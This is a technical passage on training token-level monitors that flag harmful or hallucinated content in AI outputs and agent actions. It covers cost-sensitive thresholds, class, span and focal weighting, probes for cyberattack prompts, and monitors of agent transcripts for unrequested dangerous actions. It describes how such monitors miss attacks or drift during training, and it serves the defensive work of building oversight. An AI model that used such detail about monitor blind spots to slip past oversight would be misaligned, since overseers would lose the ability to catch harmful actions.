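Unequal costs don't require any change to training. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the expected cost of each decision. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. If an item is harmful with probability $p$, an alarm has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and silence has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

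$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. The rarity of harm doesn't appear in the formula because $p$ already reflects it.

This version assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan's general rule also allows for their costs:

$$p^* = \frac{c_{FP}-c_{TN}}{(c_{FP}-c_{TN})+(c_{FN}-c_{TP})},$$

where $c_{TN}$ is the cost of correctly staying silent and $c_{TP}$ the cost of a correct alarm. Elkan warns that people often write down inconsistent costs, and uses a well-known dataset of German loan applicants as an example. Its cost table charges the bank for refusing a good customer but not for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

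The same mistake is easy to make with alarms, by counting the pharmacist's check only when the alarm is false. The check takes just as long when the dose is wrong, so it should count for correct alarms too. If a missed error is as bad as 50 checks, counting every check raises the threshold from 1/51 to 1/50, which hardly matters. If a missed error is only as bad as two checks, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

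Costs can also differ from item to item. In Elkan's example of card fraud, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth \$20, refusing a legitimate one costs \$20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. The bank should then refuse a \$100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a \$1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. Similarly, an operator could use the same monitor for an agent's calls to the live customer database and to a test copy, but set a lower threshold for the live database.

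Elkan also worked out how to build the costs into training. To make a classifier that decides at 0.5 behave as if its threshold were $p^*$, the developer multiplies the number or weight of harmless examples by $p^*/(1-p^*)$. With a cost ratio of 50, this factor is 1/50, which shifts the balance as much as weighting harmful examples by 50. But Elkan recommends training on the data as given and applying the costs afterwards. The supporting analysis covers only Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, so it doesn't show that weighting is useless for a neural monitor. The threshold rule works for any classifier that gives the right probabilities, and an operator can revise the costs without retraining. The machine-learning library scikit-learn has a tool for tuning the threshold this way after training.

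A developer who both weights harmful tokens in training and lowers the alarm threshold counts the cost twice. Training with a weight of 50 on harmful tokens makes the monitor's odds about 50 times too high, so a threshold of 0.02 triggers an alarm whenever the true probability exceeds about 0.0004.

The rule needs accurate probabilities. When a classifier ranks items well but its probabilities are too extreme, Elkan advises finding the threshold by experiment.

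### Why Gemini's weights favour false alarms

Kramár and colleagues find the threshold by experiment for their Gemini probes. They train with unweighted cross-entropy and then choose the threshold that gives the lowest weighted error on separate validation data. Their formula gives a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on everyday prompts, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the false positive rate on hard negatives, which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The validation data contained only everyday prompts and short attacks, so in practice the threshold minimises

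$$\frac{50\,\text{FPR}+5\,\text{FNR}}{55},$$

where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of attacks that the probe misses.

It may seem odd to weight false alarms ten times as heavily as missed cyberattacks. The explanation is that these weights apply to error rates, while Elkan's costs apply to individual errors. If a share $\pi$ of prompts are attacks, the expected cost per prompt is

$$\pi\, c_{FN}\,\text{FNR} + (1-\pi)\,c_{FP}\,\text{FPR}.$$

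Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. A million prompts then contain 100 attacks, so one percentage point on the miss rate is one missed attack, while one percentage point on the false positive rate is 9,999 false alarms. Weighting a point of false positive rate ten times as heavily as a point of miss rate therefore treats one missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm. If one prompt in 500 were an attack, the same weights would make a missed attack about 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

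The one-in-10,000 figure is an illustration, since Kramár and colleagues don't derive their weights from a measured attack rate. They explain that attacks are very rare and everyday prompts should almost never cause an alarm, but an occasional false alarm on a hard negative is acceptable.

They originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. With the original weight, the probe they selected for further experiments flagged 0.2% of everyday prompts and missed 16.7% of short attacks. With the higher weight, it flagged 0.7% and missed 8.6%. The change in weight affected more than the threshold, because they also used the weighted error to choose which of 100 trained copies of each probe to keep.

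### Class weights and span weights

A class weight depends on a token's label, but a developer can also weight tokens by where they are. Obeso and colleagues give a weight of 10 to every token inside an annotated entity, real or fabricated, and 1 to everything else. They do this because most tokens are easy background text that would otherwise dominate the loss.

The legal memo illustrates the difference. Suppose it has 2,000 tokens, including the names of 12 real precedents and one invented case, each 15 tokens long. The first three rows of the table give each group's share of the total weight. The last row gives the best probability for the monitor to assign to every case-name token if it has learned to recognise case names but can't yet tell real from invented.

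| | Unweighted | Class weight of 10 | Span weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case (15 tokens) | 0.8% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Real precedents (180 tokens) | 9.0% | 8.4% | 47.9% |
| Background (1,805 tokens) | 90.3% | 84.5% | 48.1% |
| Best probability for any case name | 7.7% | 45% | 7.7% |

With the class weight, the monitor can cut its loss a good deal just by giving every case name a probability of 45%. The span weight keeps that probability at 7.7%, the true share of invented names. It also gives the real precedents almost half the total weight. These are the most useful harmless tokens in the memo, because the monitor has to learn how they differ from the invented case.

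A span weight seems the better default for fabricated names, but it requires annotations of correct entities as well as wrong ones. Obeso and colleagues have both because their annotator checks every entity. The critics used by Min and colleagues quote only errors, so their labels don't show which correct numbers in a solution should get extra weight. A developer with error-only labels could use a simple program to mark every number, though that wouldn't cover reasoning errors.

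### TokenHD's weights and results

Min and colleagues use class weights in their TokenHD pipeline. Each token has a score $a_t$ between 0 and 1 from the combined critics, and the detector predicts a score $\hat s_t$. The loss for one token is

$$\ell_t = -\Big[\lambda_+\, a_t \ln \hat s_t + \lambda_-\,(1-a_t)\ln(1-\hat s_t)\Big], \qquad \lambda_+ = \frac{n_{\le\beta}}{n}, \quad \lambda_- = \frac{n_{>\beta}}{n}.$$

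Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $n_{>\beta}$ is the number with a critic score above a threshold $\beta$, and $n_{\le\beta}$ is the number of the rest. In the digoxin answer, $\lambda_+$ is 0.998 and $\lambda_-$ is 0.002. Their ratio is 499, the same as with inverse-frequency weights, but here the dose tokens keep almost the same weight they had in the unweighted loss. The balance comes entirely from reducing the weight of the harmless tokens.

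If the developer computes the weights separately for each answer, as the formula's division by the answer's own length implies, the loss balances the two classes within each answer but gives the least weight to answers with only a few wrong tokens. When a share $f$ of an answer's tokens are wrong, the average weight of its tokens is $2f(1-f)$. That is 0.004 for the digoxin answer and 0.32, or 80 times as much, for an answer with a fifth of its tokens wrong.

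In the extreme case of a clean answer, no token exceeds $\beta$, so $\lambda_-$ is 0 and false alarms add nothing to the loss. If every critic score is also 0, the loss for the whole answer is 0 whatever the detector predicts. Yet Min and colleagues added a small set of clean answers to balance their training data, and under this formula those answers would have no effect. Their code may instead compute the proportions over a batch or the whole dataset, which their description doesn't rule out.

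Anyone reusing the loss should probably compute the proportions over the whole dataset. With nine clean answers and our digoxin answer, each 2,000 tokens long, every harmless token would then have a weight of 0.0002. The clean answers would account for 90% of the penalty on false alarms, instead of none.

The per-answer formula is worse still for answers whose critic scores are all low but not zero. If a token has a critic score of 0.3 and no token in the answer exceeds $\beta$, the only remaining loss term raises the detector's score for that token. Min and colleagues avoid most such cases by discarding answers whose highest critic score is below 0.5, but a developer who copied the loss without this filter would encounter them.

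The table gives their results on Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The score on faulty solutions is token-level F1, and the score on clean solutions is the percentage of tokens the detector leaves unflagged.

| Qwen3 model | Faulty, before training | Faulty, after | Clean, before training | Clean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.86 | 63.64 | 98.94 | 94.83 |
| 1.7B | 24.00 | 64.39 | 99.93 | 98.06 |
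| 4B | 42.23 | 64.61 | 99.91 | 98.10 |
| 8B | 49.45 | 64.55 | 99.84 | 98.71 |

The smallest model improves the most on faulty solutions, but it also flags 5.2% of the tokens in clean ones, up from 1.1%. In a clean solution of 2,000 tokens, that is about 103 false flags instead of 21. On AIME-2025, a set of competition problems, the trained 0.6B detector flags 10.7% of clean tokens. A loss that ignored clean solutions could cause these false flags, but so could the model's small size, since the 8B detector flags only 1.3% of clean tokens on Math-500.

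These gains come from the training as a whole. Before training, the models wrote critiques, as the larger critics did, and afterwards they scored each token directly. To isolate the effect of the weights, Min and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with and without them and compared the two detectors at a matched score of about 96 on clean solutions. The weighted detector scored higher on faulty solutions in all four mathematics benchmarks.

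Matching the clean scores is important because a weighted detector would catch more errors simply by flagging more of everything. The comparison makes it unlikely that the weights merely acted as a lower threshold. However, it covers only one model trained on one dataset, and it doesn't compare TokenHD's weights with a span weight or a milder class weight.

### When the verdict is a single token

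A text monitor that writes its verdict may be trained on an even split of safe and unsafe examples, but each example contributes only one token to the loss. This becomes a problem if the developer also trains the model on ordinary instructions, where every token of a long response counts toward the loss.

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained Qwen3 models on 3,000 agent transcripts, each with a verdict of 1 or 0 on whether the agent did something dangerous that nobody had asked for. They mixed in 200,000 instruction examples whose responses averaged 4,000 tokens. The loss was an average over all the tokens in a batch, and there were 3,000 verdicts among 800 million other tokens, or about one in 267,000. When they shuffled the two kinds of data together, the model lost much of the benefit of the classification training.

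Leaving out the instruction data isn't a good solution, because that data helps the model answer the question in the prompt. After training only on verdicts about cyberattacks, the model kept giving those verdicts even when the prompt asked whether the user was French. Instruction training largely fixed this.

Martin and Roger found two ways to keep the benefit. One was to finish all the classification training before starting the instruction training. At all three model sizes, from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters, this worked about as well as classification training alone. The other, which they tried on the 8B model, was to multiply the loss on the verdict by 125.

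This weight is far too small to give the verdicts an equal share of the loss. Even at 125, a verdict counts for only about 3% as much as an average instruction response. It may still be enough because Martin and Roger had each Qwen3 model write its own instruction responses. The model already assigns roughly the right probabilities to the tokens in these responses, so their gradients largely cancel out at first. If so, the long responses weaken the verdicts mainly by adding tokens to the average, not by pulling the model in another direction. Responses written by another model might require a larger weight.

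The weight of 125 applies equally to verdicts of 1 and 0. Like a span weight, it makes the verdict's position count more in training without favouring either answer.

### Weights that fade during training

Class weights can also lose their effect during long training. Byrd and Lipton trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images each network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, that number no longer had a clear relationship to the weights.

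The networks' individual decisions had also become similar. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed about a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is based on majority votes of nine runs, which removes some of the random variation. Still, a large change in the weights had no more visible effect than a new random start.

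This happens when a model can separate its training data, meaning that it can put every example on the correct side of its boundary. It can then keep lowering the loss by making all its logits larger. For an example that is correct by a margin of $m$ logits, the weighted loss is approximately

$$\lambda e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln\lambda)}.$$

A weight of 499 is therefore equivalent to reducing the margin by 6.2 logits. This is a large change when typical margins are around 5, but a small one when they have grown to 100. Eventually, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the loss whatever their weights, and the boundary settles as far from both classes as possible.

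Xu and colleagues proved that for a linear model with separable data, the final direction doesn't depend on the loss weights. But the model approaches that direction very slowly. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss weights affect the constant in this bound, and therefore how quickly the model converges.

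Many monitors stop training long before the effect of weighting fades. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, while people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Min and colleagues trained their detectors for one pass, so the gain they found from weighting doesn't conflict with this result.

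Weights are more likely to lose their effect when a probe is trained on a small dataset. If activations have 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can normally separate any labelling of up to 4,097 tokens, far more than the digoxin answer contains. It can also normally separate ten harmful texts from a couple of thousand harmless ones if it reads one activation vector per text. With millions of tokens and many wrong labels, a linear probe can't separate the data, so the weights keep an effect. Xu and colleagues showed that the weights then determine the solution on the part of the data that the model can't separate. A text monitor with billions of parameters could probably fit even the wrong labels if it trained for long enough.

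Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restores some of a class weight's effect because it stops the logits from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't. But with L2 regularization, the class weight's effect depends on the strength of the penalty, which a developer normally chooses for other reasons. A cost ratio of 50 built into training might act like 50, act like 5, or have no effect. A threshold set after training doesn't have this problem, which is another reason to apply costs there. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for 1,000 passes, long enough for a class weight to fade in some of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, but the weights they gave to errors still had their full effect on the threshold.

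Removing training examples did have a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. When they left out some of the cat or dog images, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss didn't correct this. They suggest removing examples as an alternative to weighting when the training set is large enough. For a token-level monitor, the developer would drop some harmless tokens from the loss but still let the model read them as context. This could remove the correct doses and real precedents that the monitor most needs to compare with the wrong ones, so it would be better to drop mostly commas and other easy tokens.

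Xu and colleagues' analysis supports the same preference for difficult examples. In their theory and small experiments, training is faster when the examples nearest the decision boundary get the largest weights. A class weight can't single out these examples, because it gives the same weight to every harmful token, including those the monitor already recognises.

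## Focal loss and its emphasis on hard tokens

Focal loss weights each token by how wrong the monitor currently is about it. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for detecting objects in photographs. The detector checks about 100,000 overlapping regions of each image, and only a few contain an object. Most of the others are easy background that the detector soon learns to dismiss, but each still adds a small loss. Lin and colleagues argue that together these small losses can overwhelm the losses from the few regions that contain objects.

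One could treat a long answer the same way, with commas and connecting words as the background and the four dose tokens as the object. *TTLab at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) follows this reasoning and uses focal loss to find errors in machine-translated Arabic, where 80% of the tokens are correct.

### The formula and its gradient

Let $q$ be the probability that the monitor gives to a token's correct label, so $q=p$ for a harmful token and $q=1-p$ for a harmless one. (Lin and colleagues call this $p_t$, which is easy to confuse with the probability of harm at token $t$.) Focal loss is

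$$\ell_{\text{focal}} = -\alpha\,(1-q)^{\gamma}\,\ln q .$$

The factor $(1-q)^\gamma$ shrinks as the monitor becomes more confident in the correct label. $\gamma$ sets how fast it shrinks, and $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy. The class weight $\alpha$ is optional and can differ between harmful and harmless tokens. Lin and colleagues got their best results with $\gamma=2$, and most later work uses the same value.

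With $\gamma=2$, a token whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9 keeps $0.1^2$, or 1%, of its loss. A token whose correct label gets 0.1 keeps $0.9^2$, or 81%. The effect on training depends on the slope with respect to the logit, whose size (leaving out $\alpha$) is

$$(1-q)^{\gamma}\big[(1-q)-\gamma\,q\ln q\big].$$

| Probability for the correct label | Share of loss kept | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under focal loss |
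|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 0.998 | 0.0004% | 0.002 | 0.00000002 |

In the top row, the loss is 19% lower but the pull is 22% stronger. This is because improving the prediction lowers both the logarithm and the factor in front of it, so the loss falls more steeply as the prediction improves.

The factor depends on the size of the error, not its direction. Suppose a monitor has learned to react to the word "delete", so it gives a harm probability of 0.9 to a harmless deletion on a test database and 0.1 to a harmful call that wipes the live records with a different command. In both cases $q$ is 0.1, so both tokens get a factor of 0.81. Training pushes the harmless token's score down as hard as it pushes the harmful token's score up.

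### Why focal loss mostly sharpens the hard negatives

Focal loss does not correct the imbalance at the start of training, because when a monitor gives every token a probability of 0.5, focal loss multiplies every token's loss by the same factor of 0.25.

Lin and colleagues had to solve this separately. They first tried ordinary cross-entropy with the usual initialization, and training diverged. They then set the initial bias so that every region started with a predicted probability of about 0.01 of containing an object, and ordinary cross-entropy worked reasonably well. They kept this initialization for focal loss.

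If the monitor starts at a probability of 0.01 on the digoxin answer, the dose tokens supply 99.9% of the initial pull on the bias under focal loss, compared with 17% under cross-entropy. Focal loss therefore raises the bias. If the monitor still can't tell the tokens apart, it settles at a probability of about 9% for every token, although only 0.2% are wrong. Scores trained this way are therefore not probabilities. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that minimising focal loss gives the most accurate classification in the ideal case but not the true probabilities.

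Once the bias has settled, the harmful and harmless tokens exert equal and opposite total gradients on it, as they do under cross-entropy. Focal loss changes how much each harmless token contributes to its group's total. Suppose that 96 of the harmless tokens are correct digits with a score of 0.10, and the other 1,900 are tokens such as commas with a score of 0.002. The digits supply 72% of the harmless gradient under cross-entropy and more than 99.9% under focal loss.

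Lin and colleagues used a trained detector to calculate how the loss would be distributed within a set of about ten million background regions and a set of 100,000 object regions for different values of $\gamma$. Among the object regions, $\gamma$ made little difference, and the hardest fifth always accounted for roughly half the loss. Among the background regions, raising $\gamma$ to 2 moved the vast majority of the loss onto a small fraction. The main effect of focal loss was therefore to emphasize hard negatives, although people often recommend it for rare positives.

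This selection helped considerably. The table shows average precision, a measure related to PR-AUC, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Loss | Weight on objects : background | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 : 1 | 30.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 3 : 1 | 31.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 999 : 1 | 25.1 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma=2$ | 1 : 3 | 34.0 |

The best class weight for cross-entropy was 3:1. A weight of 999:1, close to what the inverse-frequency rule would give for the 1:1000 imbalance that Lin and colleagues mention, did worse than no weighting. With focal loss, the best setting gave objects less weight than background, so a developer who adds an inverse-frequency weight to focal loss is probably overcorrecting. On the digoxin answer, a weight of 499 would raise the settled probability from 9% to 50%.

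Anyone copying the method should also check how the code averages the loss. Lin and colleagues divide it by the number of regions matched to an object, not by all 100,000 regions, because most regions contribute almost nothing. Dividing by all 2,000 tokens of the digoxin answer instead of its four harmful ones would make the loss 500 times smaller. Adam would cancel most of that difference if focal loss were the only term, but not if the developer had added other losses. Clean answers have no harmful tokens, so the loss has to be divided by the number of harmful tokens in a whole batch.

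### What each loss does with five tokens

Focal loss weights each token by the monitor's current error on it, rather than by its label as a class weight does. The table compares their effects on five tokens, using a class weight of 499 on the harmful label and a focal loss with $\gamma=2$ and no class weight.

| Token | Label | Harm score | Cross-entropy | Class weight | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
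| Comma | harmless | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000003 |
| Correct dose that looks wrong | harmless | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Wrong dose, missed | harmful | 0.1 | 0.90 | 449 | 1.10 |
| Wrong dose, recognised | harmful | 0.9 | 0.10 | 50 | 0.003 |
| Correct dose with a wrong label | harmful | 0.1 | 0.90 | 449 | 1.10 |

Easy background keeps its full pull under the class weight, although the harmful tokens now outweigh it. Focal loss removes it almost entirely.

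Both methods emphasise the missed dose relative to the comma. But the class weight also gives a pull of 50 to the dose that the monitor already recognises, far more than it gives to the correct dose that the monitor wrongly flags. Focal loss drops the recognised dose and weights the two mistakes equally. This is an advantage over a class weight for a monitor that has to tell a wrong number from a right one. A span weight has some of the same effect because it gives more weight to all the numbers, easy or hard.

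The missed dose and the mislabelled one have identical entries in every column because both have a harmful label and a low score, and the losses use only the label and the score. The monitor should learn from the missed dose and ignore the mislabelled one, but no setting of $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ makes a loss treat them differently.

### Wrong labels stay hard

If the monitor can learn a correctly labelled hard token, the token eventually becomes easy and focal loss gives it little weight. But focal loss keeps giving a mislabelled token a high weight for as long as the monitor classifies it correctly, because the correct prediction disagrees with the label.

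Suppose an annotator misses one of the four dose tokens and wrongly flags 20 correct ones, roughly the error rates from the earlier labelling example. Suppose the monitor has still learned to score the tokens correctly, giving 0.9 to all four dose tokens and 0.01 to everything else. The 21 mislabelled tokens then supply 51% of the total pull under cross-entropy and 99.9% under focal loss. Focal loss hardly changes the pull on each mislabelled token, but the 1,979 correctly labelled tokens no longer counterbalance it.

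Annotation mistakes do less damage when they are scattered at random, because their effects on $w$ partly cancel out. If the annotator regularly flags real but obscure citations, the effects add up and the monitor learns to flag citations for being obscure.

When data may contain errors, statisticians usually use robust losses, which reduce the influence of examples with large errors. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that focal loss does the reverse, and *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) warns that its emphasis on misclassified examples could be counterproductive when the labels are noisy.

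Experiments show a milder effect. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) compares losses on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with deliberately corrupted training labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent at the end of training. Generalized cross-entropy is a robust loss.

| Wrong training labels | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Generalized cross-entropy |
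|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.50 | 89.70 | 89.36 |
| 40%, spread evenly over classes | 58.05 | 58.23 | 82.19 |
| 40%, asymmetric | 73.85 | 74.68 | 73.36 |

Focal loss did no worse than cross-entropy with noisy labels, though both did badly. A likely reason is that a large network trained for long enough becomes extremely confident about its correctly labelled examples, so they lose their influence under cross-entropy too. Focal loss's extra sensitivity to label noise should matter more for a simple probe or a short training run, where correctly labelled examples would keep some influence under cross-entropy. The last row is also discouraging, because the robust loss didn't help with asymmetric noise either. Asymmetric noise favours particular confusions between classes, which is closer to how a language model mislabels text.

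A developer could also remove suspicious tokens from the loss. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) trained small models to find names, such as those of people and diseases, using labels written by language models. Their method drops a token when the small model predicts a different label but isn't very confident in that prediction. This discards many hard tokens, but it isn't quite the reverse of focal loss, because tokens stay in the loss when the model confidently predicts a different label.

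Applying one such rule to every disagreement lowered the average F1 on a dataset of chemicals and diseases from 69.6 with cross-entropy to 64.4. Dropping only suspicious tokens labelled as background gave 70.7. Overlooked names were the most common annotation error in that dataset. In one set of Wikipedia labels, most errors were words wrongly labelled as names, and dropping suspicious tokens labelled as names raised F1 from 60.2 to 64.8.

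The second rule seems risky for a monitor, even though it appears to suit monitor data, where annotators seem to make more false flags than misses. Its equivalent would drop tokens that are labelled harmful but that the monitor scores as harmless, including every dose error it hasn't yet learned to detect. Losing a few real names does little harm when thousands remain, but losing four dose tokens could remove the entire signal the monitor needs to learn. It seems safer to use the loss to choose which labels to check. A person can review the tokens that still have a high loss late in training, correct the wrong labels and keep the rest.

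### Tokens that are hard for other reasons

Some correctly labelled tokens also never become easy. The correct dose of digoxin is 0.125 milligrams, or 125 micrograms. A probe that reads from left to right must score the "1" in "the daily dose is 1" before the text continues as either "125 micrograms" or "1.25 milligrams", which is ten times the correct dose. If both continuations are equally common in training, the best probability it can give for that digit is 0.5. Focal loss keeps 25% of the loss on this token but 1% on a token whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9, so it emphasizes a distinction that the probe can't yet make.

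Su, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MiLe Loss*, found a similar problem when they used focal loss to train language models. After "I like playing", the words "basketball", "football" and "golf" are all reasonable. The word in the training text might get a probability of only 0.18, so focal loss treats it as difficult although the model has made no mistake. They replaced the factor with one based on how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. Their smallest model averaged 49.14% on eight language tasks with cross-entropy, 49.54% with focal loss and 49.93% with the new factor. This fix wouldn't help a monitor with two labels, because the spread is greatest when each label has a probability of 0.5, so the ambiguous digit would get the most weight.

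Wide annotations label more harmless tokens as harmful, such as those in "born in 2002", and focal loss keeps pushing their scores up. The softmax-weighted loss of Alfano and colleagues instead emphasizes the tokens in a chunk that already have the highest harm scores.

Focal loss also differs from the weighting that Xu and colleagues' theory supports, which emphasises examples near the decision boundary. Among tokens the monitor classifies correctly, focal loss gives the most weight to those near the boundary. But it gives even more weight to tokens far on the wrong side, where mislabelled tokens tend to end up.

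### Liang and Wang's hallucination probe

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, built a probe around focal loss. It reads the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it is a small multilayer network (an MLP) instead of a linear formula. Its training loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}} + \lambda_{\text{span}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{span}} + \lambda_{\text{sparse}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} .$$

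The first term of the training loss applies focal loss to individual tokens. The span term combines the token scores in each annotated entity, giving high scores more weight, and applies focal loss to the result. The sparsity term penalizes high scores on more than a few tokens, and the last term keeps the language model's predictions from changing.

The training labels come from the same kind of pipeline that Obeso and colleagues used. Liang and Wang compare their probe with a linear one on long factual answers (LongFact and an augmented version of it), medical answers (HealthBench) and trivia questions.

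| Dataset | AUC, linear | AUC, MLP | Recall at 10% false positives, linear | Recall at 10% false positives, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.9022 | 0.9528 | 0.6891 | 0.7024 |
| LongFact, augmented | 0.8894 | 0.9404 | 0.6103 | 0.6395 |
| HealthBench | 0.9648 | 0.9549 | 0.7350 | 0.7695 |
| TriviaQA | 0.8336 | 0.9223 | 0.1730 | 0.6891 |

On LongFact, the AUC rises by five points, but recall at a 10% false positive rate rises by only 1.3 points. The AUC figures are also suspect because they match the accuracy figures to four decimal places for every probe on every dataset. AUC and accuracy measure different things, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

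The other results offer some clues about which. If $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall at the working threshold, the share of tokens that are hallucinated must be

$$\frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{(1-R)+R\,(1-P)/P}.$$

On HealthBench, this gives 2.94% for the linear probe and 2.93% for the MLP. The two should agree because the test set is the same, and they would be unlikely to match this closely if the figures were really AUCs. Liang and Wang also describe the rise on LongFact as an improvement in accuracy. But the same formula gives 18.0% and 9.5% for the two LongFact probes, which can't both be right.

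If the HealthBench figures are accuracies, a monitor that never raises an alarm would score 97.1%, higher than both probes. If the MLP's LongFact figure is an AUC, the MLP's recall, which is only 70% at a 10% false positive rate, would have to average at least 98% at higher rates. The reported gain in AUC is therefore weak evidence.

Recall rises by a large amount only on TriviaQA, from 0.1730 to 0.6891. The higher figure matches the linear probe's result on LongFact exactly, which may be a coincidence or another copying error.

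Even with reliable numbers, comparing the MLP with the linear probe couldn't show what focal loss contributes, because the two probes have different architectures. Liang and Wang also removed the terms of the loss one at a time. Removing the focal term lowered AUC by 0.372 and recall by 0.441, much more than removing any other term. But this takes away the only loss on individual tokens and leaves focal loss in the span term, so the drop shows that the probe needs token-level training. Measuring the effect of the factor $(1-q)^\gamma$ would require replacing the focal term with plain cross-entropy and keeping everything else the same, and they report no such test.

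### Comparisons with class weights on text

Better-controlled comparisons find little difference. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) trained detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers in which annotators marked 5.6% of the tokens as hallucinated. The detectors read 33 features of each token rather than activations. These features include whether the word appears in the source document and how probable it is under another language model. Itkin compared class-weighted cross-entropy with focal loss at $\gamma=2$, training each version from ten random starting points. *MUTEX* (2026) made a similar comparison in preliminary experiments on toxic passages in Urdu.

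| Task and detector | Class-weighted cross-entropy | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated tokens, recurrent network (Itkin) | AUROC 0.839, F1 0.254 | AUROC 0.840, F1 0.248 |
| Hallucinated tokens, transformer (Itkin) | AUROC 0.805, F1 0.204 | AUROC 0.799, F1 0.209 |
| Toxic spans (*MUTEX*) | F1 0.600 | F1 0.594 |

In Itkin's recurrent network, focal loss raised recall from 65.4% to 67.0% and lowered precision from 15.8% to 15.2%. Per 1,000 tokens, the network caught about one more hallucinated token and produced about 14 more false flags. Since AUROC barely changed, lowering the threshold slightly would probably have had much the same effect.

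Probes with equal AUROCs can still differ in ways that matter in use. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares 26 ways of choosing and labelling a probe's training tokens, and finds that AUROC varies little between them while warning coverage varies several-fold. Itkin's precision and recall also changed little, but nobody has checked whether focal loss changes how early an alarm comes.

Focal loss also takes more tuning. *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (2025) tested five combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ against class-weighted cross-entropy, with 30 runs of each. One combination reached the highest accuracy, 91.9% compared with 88.2% for the class weights, but it didn't beat them on F1 or AUC. The study ultimately used class weights because they gave the most balanced results and needed no tuning.

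These comparisons omit unweighted cross-entropy, on which the evidence is mixed. *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (2026), on detecting personal data, reports that every model trained with an unweighted loss had an F1 near zero. It attributes this to the 83% of tokens that contain no personal data. That imbalance is mild, and other models have worked despite worse. In *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?*, Golde, Haller and Akbik (2026) trained working models with plain cross-entropy on data where most of the candidates were negative. After comparing it with positive weights, focal loss and two other losses, they concluded that a simple loss is generally sufficient. The failure on personal data may have had another cause, such as the 165 classes the models had to distinguish.

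None of these studies tests focal loss under extreme class imbalance, where it should help most. Itkin's data have about 17 harmless tokens for every hallucinated one, whereas Lin and colleagues designed focal loss for ratios of around 1,000 to 1. An agent session with a 20-token destructive call among 100,000 tokens has a ratio of 5,000 to 1, and most of its harmless tokens are probably easy to classify. Focal loss might well beat a class weight there, but the labels would have to be very accurate. If an annotator wrongly flagged one harmless token in 1,000, the session would have 100 false positive labels for 20 true ones, and focal loss would keep emphasizing all 100.

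## Losses that let the monitor pick the decisive tokens

Class weights and focal loss both need a label on every token. If a pharmacist has only rejected the digoxin answer as a whole, a developer can copy that rejection to every token, but nearly all of the resulting labels will be wrong.

A monitor trained on copied labels learns to predict whether a token comes from a rejected answer. The sentence explaining how digoxin works appears in accepted and rejected answers alike, so if half the training answers are rejected, the best prediction for its tokens is a probability of 0.5.

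Copied labels also push a nearly correct monitor in the wrong direction. Suppose it gives the four dose tokens a logit of 3 (a probability of 0.95) and the other 1,996 tokens a logit of −2 (0.12). Cross-entropy then pushes each dose token's logit up with a strength of 0.05 and each harmless token's logit up with a strength of 0.88, so the harmless tokens get 99.99% of the total upward push.

### Bags of tokens

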